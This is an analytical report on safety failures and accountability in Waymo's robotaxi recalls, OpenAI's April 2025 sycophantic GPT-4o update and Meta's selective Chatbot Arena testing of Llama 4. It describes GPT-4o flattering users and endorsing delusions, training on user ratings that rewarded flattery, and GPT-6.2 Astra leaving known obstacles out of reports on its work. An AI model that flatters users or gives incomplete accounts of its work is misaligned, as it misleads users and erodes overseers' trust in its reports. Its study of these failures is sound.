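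## Waymo, stopped school buses and closed freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was among the competitors that kept expanding. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Its cars injure people far less often per mile than human drivers do, but they have kept passing stopped school buses and driving into closed stretches of freeway even after Waymo recalled its software over each fault.

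Waymo owns its cars and knows when each one received new software, so the school bus remedy has an exact date. This makes the redemption defence easier to check here than in Tesla's recall query, where part of the fix depended on owners opting in.

### The school bus remedy

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side while children were getting off. A local television station aired the video, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation based on this one incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week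 had very probably done the same thing before.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release.

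| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The faulty software reaches the fleet broadly |
| 22 September | A Waymo drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5 November | Waymo begins sending out the fix, and writes to the Austin school district |
| 17 November | The fix has reached every affected car |
| 20 November | The district counts 19 violations and asks Waymo to stop driving at school hours |
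| 5 December | Waymo announces a recall and declines to stop |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 cars |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymos pass two more buses in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

In its letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had given assurances, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one of the five, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates "are clearly not working as intended".

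It was too early to know that, because the rollout took until 17 November and some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. But if Waymo told a school district that the updates were in place when it had only started sending them out that day, it helped create the confusion.

The district wanted Waymo off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and CBT News reported that it did not explain why it refused. Complying would have been expensive, since the request covered about eight hours a day, including both rush hours.

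Every affected car already had the new software by the time Waymo filed the recall, so any violation after 17 November was evidence about how well the remedy worked. The district's count was 20 in early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Two more incidents the following week brought it to at least 22 by mid-January.

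### The remote agent who answered "No"

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, has published a preliminary account of the first of those two incidents. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was driving east through Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear daylight. A school bus had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

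The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle drove past before the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the bus's arms were still out. The car behind did the same, and nobody crashed.

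The November remedy may have worked here exactly as Waymo described it. It keeps a car from leaving when the car calculates that it is in the bus's way. This car left because a person had wrongly told it that there was no active school bus to wait for. The two failures look identical to the students at the kerb, but a software engineer who checked only whether the old miscalculation had come back would find nothing wrong.

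In the Cruise case, critics pointed out that the company could have made its car wait for a remote operator before moving. Waymo had that safeguard, and its remote operator made a mistake. Waymo could call this operator error, which would be a compliance defence, but the operator is part of the service Waymo sells. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis have "a lot of human components behind the scenes".

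Better software can still reduce such errors, though it can't do much about the agents' mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses a week, that the cars ask an agent about one in 20 of them, and that agents answer wrongly one time in 100. The cars will then pass five stopped buses a week, even if they follow every answer exactly. Waymo could lower that number by improving the cameras' recognition so that cars ask less often, or by training the agents and sending them a clearer picture. Asking a second agent would help less than it might seem, because both would be looking at the same video.

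Waymo could also limit the effect of an agent's "No". A car that suspects a school bus is present could stay put until the bus moves, whatever the agent answers, because waiting too long delays the car by a few minutes, while leaving too early could kill a child. But stationary robotaxis block traffic and emergency crews, as San Francisco complained about Cruise, and Waymo was trying to prevent such blockages when it built the feature that caused the original fault.

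Five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus on one Austin street had human drivers. Education Week (2026) also reported that some of the school districts' videos show human drivers passing buses alongside the Waymos. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people do this and, to the company's credit, still decided to recall the software. A proper comparison would require the number of passes per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymos and human drivers, which the count from one street doesn't provide.

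### What "a majority" can mean

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the recall query covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Those vehicles make up about three-quarters of the fleet, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). NHTSA opened the query because "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total confidential.

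Most of the incidents came after the remedy, so it did not end the problem. It may still have made incidents less frequent, because the later period was much longer. Waymo's faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while roughly 36 weeks of school passed between the end of the rollout and the recall query. Even if weekly incidents had fallen by two-thirds, there would have been a third more incidents in the later period than in the earlier one. The fleet was also driving more. Waymo's published totals imply around 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, up from NHTSA's figure of two million in October 2025.

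Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If accurate, this is strong evidence that something worked. The recall report lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the 20 or so school weeks from April to early November 2026, and luck would not explain a drop to zero.

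But the reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that the November update was sufficient. If the incidents did stop by the end of March, all those after the update took place within about 15 school weeks, yet they outnumbered those from the nine weeks before it. The weekly number would then have fallen by less than 40 per cent after the update (somewhat more per mile), and most of the improvement would be due to changes Waymo made later. Alternatively, incidents may have continued after March without citations, since not every violation leads to one. The earliest event in the recall report, on 22 September 2025, did not, for example.

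The redemption defence was wrong when Waymo gave it in December 2025, but a later version of it may have become right by late 2026. NHTSA could settle the matter by publishing the incidents by month, along with the software version and any remote agent's response for each incident.

### Closed freeways

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, and within days it suspended freeway rides. The suspension came one day after Waymo stopped all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, a problem for which it had issued a recall two weeks earlier (SFist, 2026).

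In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the construction zones, according to a report linked in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Separately, a Waymo appeared to try to get around police cars holding back traffic.

The California DMV, which had suspended Cruise three years earlier, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had kept entering places where people were working despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).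 The pause was still in force on 20 November (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*). The DMV's order has no end date, and Waymo has to demonstrate that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo responded more carefully to this problem than to the one with school buses. It took the cars off the freeway, changed the software and returned in stages, but the fault reappeared about three months later. One likely reason is that construction closures vary more than stopped school buses, which look much the same everywhere. Crews lay out cones, signs and trucks differently each night, so a car can handle every closure in a test set and still misread the next one.

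Three Waymos entered the same closure. Cars running identical software are likely to repeat a mistake in the same place until someone intervenes, whereas human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, so if one Waymo endangers a crew, another may soon do the same.

Waymo told Sataua that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. This matters, but it is weak evidence that the next incursion will be harmless. Space Shuttle managers had also taken reassurance from O-rings that eroded without failing.

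### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's safety statistics are a much better answer. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Its published reductions imply about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death for human drivers, against about three for Waymo. A count that small could be low by chance, but even at nearly nine, the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, the reduction would be about 85 per cent. Waymo had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

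The method avoids the worst problems with Tesla's figures. Waymo counts airbag crashes against airbag crashes, excludes freeways from the human figures, and adjusts for the parts of each city where it drives most. It also publishes the identifying number of every crash report it used, so that other researchers can repeat the calculation. Other comparisons point the same way:

| Comparison | What it counted | Reduction against human drivers |
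|---|---|---|
| Waymo's website, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |
| Waymo's website, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| Peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers (2025), 56.7 million miles | Suspected serious injuries | 85% |
| Insurance study, 25.3 million miles | Bodily-injury claims | 92% |
| Teoh and colleagues (2026) | Crashes serious enough to report to police | 68% |

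The figure for the peer-reviewed study comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the insurance result, which addresses the objection that robotaxis are simply newer than the average car. Waymo's reduction in injury claims was 90 per cent even against recent models with modern driver assistance.

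The lowest figure, 68 per cent, is for a broader class of crashes, many of which hurt nobody. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites it and gives one reason injury figures overstate the safety of driverless cars. About half of the driverless cars in the federal crash reports had no passengers, so there was nobody inside to hurt. Among fairly severe crashes, 28 per cent injured someone when the car was driverless, compared with 66 per cent when a human was driving. The share for driverless cars rose to 44 per cent when they had passengers aboard, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap.

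They probably explain less of Waymo's overall advantage. Whether an airbag goes off depends mainly on how hard the vehicles collide, and Waymo's crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82 per cent. Jang's other results are also consistent with careful driving. In fairly severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into them.

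Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so some of those miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. Tesla's 12 billion miles have the same problem. Deaths are also too few to compare precisely, because at the usual American death rate, average drivers would have caused only about three over Waymo's whole distance. Neither problem comes close to cancelling a reduction of this size, and it is reasonable to conclude that on city streets Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers would.

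### What the average can decide

None of this conflicts with the school bus record, because an injury rate counts only injuries. If a Waymo passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the drive counts as a mile or so without an injury, even if a child was two steps away.

A fault can even injure people without changing the average much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the school bus fault injured one child every 50 million miles. Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would still round to 82 per cent. If every one of those injuries were serious, its advantage in serious injuries would fall further, from 95 to about 85 per cent. At 3.5 million miles a week, the fault would injure three or four children a year. Waymo reportedly plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars (Claims Journal), and at that size the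 same fault would injure about 18 children a year.

Waymo's average safety record is the right evidence for deciding whether it should be allowed to carry passengers in a city. On present figures, banning its cars over the school bus incidents would send riders back to human drivers, who injure more people. But the average is poor evidence of whether a particular remedy worked or whether the cars belong in a particular place. It can't be used to compare Waymo with human drivers on freeways, because Waymo's human benchmarks exclude them. California's order fits the evidence well in this respect, because it took the cars off freeways and left them on the streets where their record is strong.

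A company also shouldn't excuse a known fault because human drivers commit the same offence. Waymo can update all its cars within two weeks, whereas nobody can correct every driver in Austin at once. Once a company knows about a fault, it should compare its cars' driving with how they would drive if the fault were fixed.

Austin's request that Waymo stop operating during school hours is the hardest case because the two kinds of evidence conflict. According to Waymo, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, while its own cars have 0.52. At those rates, if people had driven the school-hour trips instead, there would have been nearly three more injury crashes per million miles. Waymo could have made that serious argument to the district, and it would have been stronger if Waymo had also offered to keep its cars off streets with bus stops during those hours until a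 few months had passed without a violation.

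## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update

Waymo's injury rate did not count cases in which its cars passed school buses without injuring anyone. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a similar gap in its tests of an updated GPT-4o model in April 2025. The tests measured whether people liked the model's answers, and people liked flattering ones. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it four days later.

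AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, so a model can earn high ratings by exploiting the raters' quirks instead of giving better answers.

### Four days in April

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April. It finished the next day, and users soon posted examples of the new behaviour. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine, and quoted the line "You are divine and chosen". Bloomberg reported that it had written affirmations in support of an eating disorder, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

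Such posts are poor evidence of how often the model flattered people, because users share the most absurd answers. But OpenAI had its own usage data, and by Sunday it had reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could raise safety concerns about mental health.

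Late on Sunday, staff tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

### How user ratings could reward flattery

In a short explanation published on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the explanation "relatively thin". Three days later OpenAI published a much longer account, which reminded Willison of a good engineering report after an outage.

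In its longer account, OpenAI says it refines models by reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score a model's replies on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

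A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or with flattery:

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the primary signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score from user ratings | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total if ratings count for 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Total if ratings count for 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

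Training discourages flattery until ratings count for about 29 per cent, when the two replies tie. Above that, it encourages flattery, even though nobody has changed the primary signal or asked for a more flattering model.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI would have to train the same update without the ratings and compare the two models to establish how much the ratings contributed. It has not provided that comparison, so the ratings remain a probable but unproven cause.

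### Why OpenAI released it

Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update:

| Check | What it found | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | Supported it |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model | Decided it |
| Expert testers' impressions | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Outweighed |
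| Safety tests | Mostly looked for help given to malicious users | Could have blocked it, but for other problems |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process | None |

OpenAI framed the decision as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call". As in the cases that Barkett and colleagues describe, the burden of proof fell on the people urging caution. The testers could hardly have met it, because OpenAI had no launch test that could measure what worried them. Yet its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems.

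OpenAI also gave the favourable numbers too much weight. It had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then evaluated it partly by counting them. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in the trial.

OpenAI measured the wrong outcome, so a larger trial would not have helped. Someone whose delusion the model endorses may well press thumbs-up, and adding more such people would only raise the score. Pinch's question about similarity is easy to answer here, because the trial used real users of the real product.

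OpenAI's decision to release the update looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. The testers were mostly worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The weight their objections deserved also depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to three-quarters of the bad ones and a quarter of the good ones. An objection then raises the chance that an update is bad from 10 to 25 per cent. That is enough to justify delaying a release for a few days while someone writes a test for whatever is bothering the testers, but not cancelling it.

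### The promises and the later record

OpenAI made several promises in May 2025. Outsiders can check some of them against its system cards, documents that describe the safety tests of its models.

| Promise | Public record up to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Behaviour problems can block a launch, even when the numbers look good | Blocking tests before staff could use GPT-6 Astra, though for a different kind of problem |
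| Sycophancy tests in the launch process | A published score for GPT-5, but no heading for sycophancy among GPT-6 Astra's behaviour tests |
| More weight on testers' impressions | Not visible from outside |
| Wider tests of behaviour | Tests of emotional reliance and mental health since October 2025 |
| Explanations of updates and their known limitations | System cards that disclose setbacks and corrections |

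OpenAI has kept its promise of new tests better than its other promises. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the model's main version, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described work with more than 170 mental health experts, which the company said had reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about distress by 65 to 80 per cent. One of its new tests checks for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The mental health tests cover signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, according to LLMBase's summary of the GPT-5.1 card.

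By September 2026 OpenAI was also testing models in long conversations with simulated users, whose messages depend on the model's answers. These tests address the weakness it had admitted in April 2025, that it had not considered how conversations develop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

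These tests partly cover sycophancy but don't replace a test for it. They count a reply as a failure if it breaks OpenAI's safety policies. Praising a hopeless business plan probably breaks none of those policies, so a model could pass every test and still flatter people about ordinary decisions. OpenAI may well run a separate sycophancy test without giving it a heading in the card, but readers can't tell from the card how Astra would compare with GPT-4o on one.

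OpenAI's promise to block launches is harder to judge. The best evidence would be a launch that it quietly stopped, but outsiders would probably never hear of one. OpenAI introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" before its staff could use Astra widely, but it did so after one of the security incidents with its agents in 2026, not because of flattery.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, provides a partial test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, reports that the model and its smaller counterpart did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions resemble flattery because they give the user a more pleasing report than the work deserves. Deception was also on OpenAI's list of behaviours that could block a launch.

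OpenAI measured the setback, disclosed it and released the models anyway. That doesn't break its promise to treat such problems as possible reasons to stop, but it leaves open how bad a problem would have to be before OpenAI stopped. Personality was also on the list. Mowshowitz (2026) records in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the launch that more work was needed to make the models "nice to work with".

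### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The restored model was not the update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and people had ordinary reasons to want it, such as its writing style or work they had built around it. But GPT-4o had just scored nearly three times as high as its replacement for sycophancy in OpenAI's own test. In May, after withdrawing the update, the company had written that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly, yet three months later it gave in to users who wanted GPT-4o back.

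Adults may reasonably choose a warmer chatbot, and taking away one that people depend on can itself cause distress. OpenAI could have taken both points into account by showing subscribers the two scores when they chose a model.

### What the lawsuits allege

Most of the facts about the April launch come from OpenAI, which had little reason to make itself look worse, so they are about as well established as anything in this case. The lawsuits go further, claiming that ChatGPT's agreeableness was deliberate and that it injured or killed people.

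In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him over months of conversations. OpenAI denied causing his death. In its reply to the court, it argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had contributed, and said that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. The misuse argument relies on the terms of use, and is weak in this setting because someone in a crisis is unlikely to follow them. The number of referrals is more relevant, but a court would also need to know what the model wrote between them.

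Adam Raine died two weeks before the flattering update. If his parents are right about GPT-4o's part in his death, the fault was already present in versions that OpenAI never withdrew.

In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general asked AI developers to test models for sycophantic and delusional answers before release, and OpenAI replied that it shared their concerns, according to California Insider. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, quoting the company's admission about GPT-4o and calling the sycophancy a designed feature, PPC Land reported. Later that month, 42 states demanded records from OpenAI on subjects that included sycophancy, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

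On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that OpenAI already faced dozens of private suits.

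OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. These measures address part of the complaint, but the states also accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults.

The claim that OpenAI designed the sycophancy is the hardest to support from the company's published accounts. They show that it rewarded approval and ignored a warning, but not that it wanted ChatGPT to flatter users. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio alone is weak evidence of sycophancy, because "yes" is often the right answer. A better measure would be how often ChatGPT agreed when it should have disagreed.

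It is even harder to establish from individual cases whether ChatGPT caused deaths. Worldwide, about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of any 500 million people would die by suicide each year without any chatbot, so some deaths will follow conversations with ChatGPT by coincidence. But if a chatbot with 500 million users raised their risk by one per cent, it would cause about 450 deaths a year. Transcripts can show what the model wrote to someone, but estimating its overall effect would require comparing similar people who used different versions, or none.

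### Did the quick withdrawal close the question too early?

There is good evidence that OpenAI learned from the episode. It acted within days and disclosed that it had overruled its testers, which outsiders might never have discovered. Cruise's staff, by contrast, relied on a video played over a bad connection to show that its car had dragged a pedestrian. OpenAI then reported a sycophancy score for its next major model and built tests for the more dangerous kinds of agreement.

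The withdrawal also made the problem look smaller than it was, as if it had lasted only four days in April. Restoring the old version removed whatever the April update had added, but not the flattery that was already there. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery before the update, and the company's later scores show that GPT-4o still had room to improve after the withdrawal. So did GPT-5, if a single update in October 2025 could remove most of its unsatisfactory responses to people in distress.

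OpenAI seems to have learned more about testing for harmful agreement than about putting the results of those tests ahead of users' approval when the two conflict. The main evidence for the second point is the restoration of GPT-4o, which is only one decision.

OpenAI would get a firmer answer by running the same test on every model it still has. In the Astra card, it compares each model mainly with recent predecessors, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable because the tests and graders change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the models have improved since April 2025, even if each one beats the last. OpenAI could keep one set of sycophancy prompts unpublished, so that nobody trains a model on them, and report every new model's score beside that of the GPT-4o version it withdrew.

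## Llama 4 and selective testing on a public leaderboard

OpenAI judged its flattering update partly by whether its own users liked it. Chatbot Arena, a public website, also measures user approval, ranking models from many companies by votes. Because an outside organization counts the votes, companies advertise a high rank as independent evidence. In April 2025, Meta advertised a rank earned by a different model from the one it released.

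### How blind votes become a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor then votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and learns the models' names only afterwards. Blind voting keeps a maker's reputation out of the result. Visitors also write their own prompts, so there is no fixed answer key for a model to memorize.

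The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the scores that best fit all the votes. If one model's score is *d* points above another's, the formula predicts that it will win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, excluding ties. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 13-point lead about 52 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice a 13-point difference in daily use, but it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Those places matter because investors were judging billions of dollars of spending by these scores, according to Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

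### Second place, then 32nd

Llama 4 was a family of open-weight models, which anyone could download. In its launch announcement, Meta reported that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the Arena. That put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", and testers soon noticed that this was not the version it had released, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported.

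LMArena, which runs the site and is now called Arena, then added the downloadable Maverick, which came 32nd. The Decoder reported the new rank but cautioned that the gaps between models are often small, so the fall in rank may make the released model look worse than it was. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, on a scale that combines many benchmarks.

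Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one was "chat optimized". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta had not explicitly broken the Arena's rules. LMArena replied that Meta's reading of those rules was not what it expected from model makers, and that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also released more than 2,000 of the contests for the public to inspect.

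Meta relied on a version of the interpretive defence, since it had labelled the chat version and never claimed that the downloadable version would score 1417. But it quoted the score in a sentence praising Maverick's performance for its cost, and customers who downloaded Maverick could not get that performance.

Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions in standard benchmarks, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta vice-president, denied. His denial doesn't settle the Arena complaint, because a company can tune a model to please voters without seeing their questions in advance. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving with many complaints about the company, but on this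 point his account matches Meta's own announcement and is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial.

### The 27 variants

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before the launch. The researchers had analysed records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 makers. Those records left out private tests, so they also used a script to collect 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025. The script prompted the unnamed models to identify themselves, sent a follow-up question (such as what the capital of England is), and voted for a tie to avoid disturbing the rankings.

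The script found 27 private models whose responses identified them as Llama or as trained by Meta. It also found ten from Google and seven from Amazon. On a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, it found another 16 from Meta.

A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and for seven of the 27 Meta variants the attribution rests on four or fewer answers. The script also ran just before Meta's launch, so it may have missed similar bursts of testing by other makers at other times. One of the Meta variants, code-named "spider", called the question about its identity "refreshingly direct", which suggests the style of answer Meta was testing on voters. Singh and colleagues do not establish which variant became the advertised one.

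Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the Arena. That gave them a motive to find fault, but also access to data that most outsiders lack.

They used some of that data to study a second advantage. Makers that serve their own models to the Arena receive every prompt sent to those models and can learn what visitors ask. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent. Old prompts help with new contests because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January.

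To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on data mixes containing 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. On a set of 500 Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of contests against a small Llama model. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. The Arena data had made the model better at Arena-style prompts but no better at the exam. Arena objected that another AI model, rather than human voters, had judged the contests. This is a fair reason not to convert the gain into leaderboard points, though the contrast with MMLU remains.

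Other parts of the dispute are smaller than they look. Arena complained that Singh and colleagues had put open models' share of the leaderboard at 8.8 per cent, when by its own count the share was 40.9 per cent. The 8.8 per cent covers only fully open-source models. They list another 29.7 per cent for open-weight models such as Llama, which brings their total to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure.

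They also report that OpenAI and Google models appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, while the start-up Reka peaked at 3.3 per cent. But these are the highest values from many daily samples of 100 to about 200 contests, so chance inflates them, especially for companies with many models. Arena does show leading models more often, and says it does so to give visitors a better experience.

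Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any maker could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" that all makers may test multiple variants, so the earlier policy had evidently not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing models privately.

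### What the best of 27 is worth

Suppose that the 27 variants were equally good and that each received 3,000 votes. Their scores would still differ because of random variation in the votes. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is about 347/√*n* points for *n* votes, or 6.3 points here. Any one score has about a 1 in 44 chance of being at least two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 is that far off is 46 per cent. On average, the highest score is 2.0 standard errors too high, so the maker can expect to gain about 13 points by publishing only that score, without improving the model.

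If the variants' true scores differ, the best score rises further, but luck accounts for a smaller share of the gain. In the table, these true scores are assumed to follow a bell curve, and their standard deviation measures how much they differ.

| Votes per variant | Spread of true scores (points) | Best score above the average variant | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
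| 3,000 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 24 | 7 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 42 | 4 |

Most of the argument between the researchers and Arena is about whether the variants differ. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points, using an approximation that overestimates it. The exact answer is about 14, and Arena's simulation gave about 11. The researchers' main simulation assumes that the variants differ, and it gives a much larger gain of around 50 points from 20 variants. Arena had criticized an earlier figure of 100 points, arguing in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation confused real differences with random error. Arena added that helping makers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

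Arena is right that luck accounts for little of a large gain. The effect of luck also shrinks as new people vote on the released model. If Arena pools 3,000 old votes with 9,000 new ones, the 13 points fall to about three.

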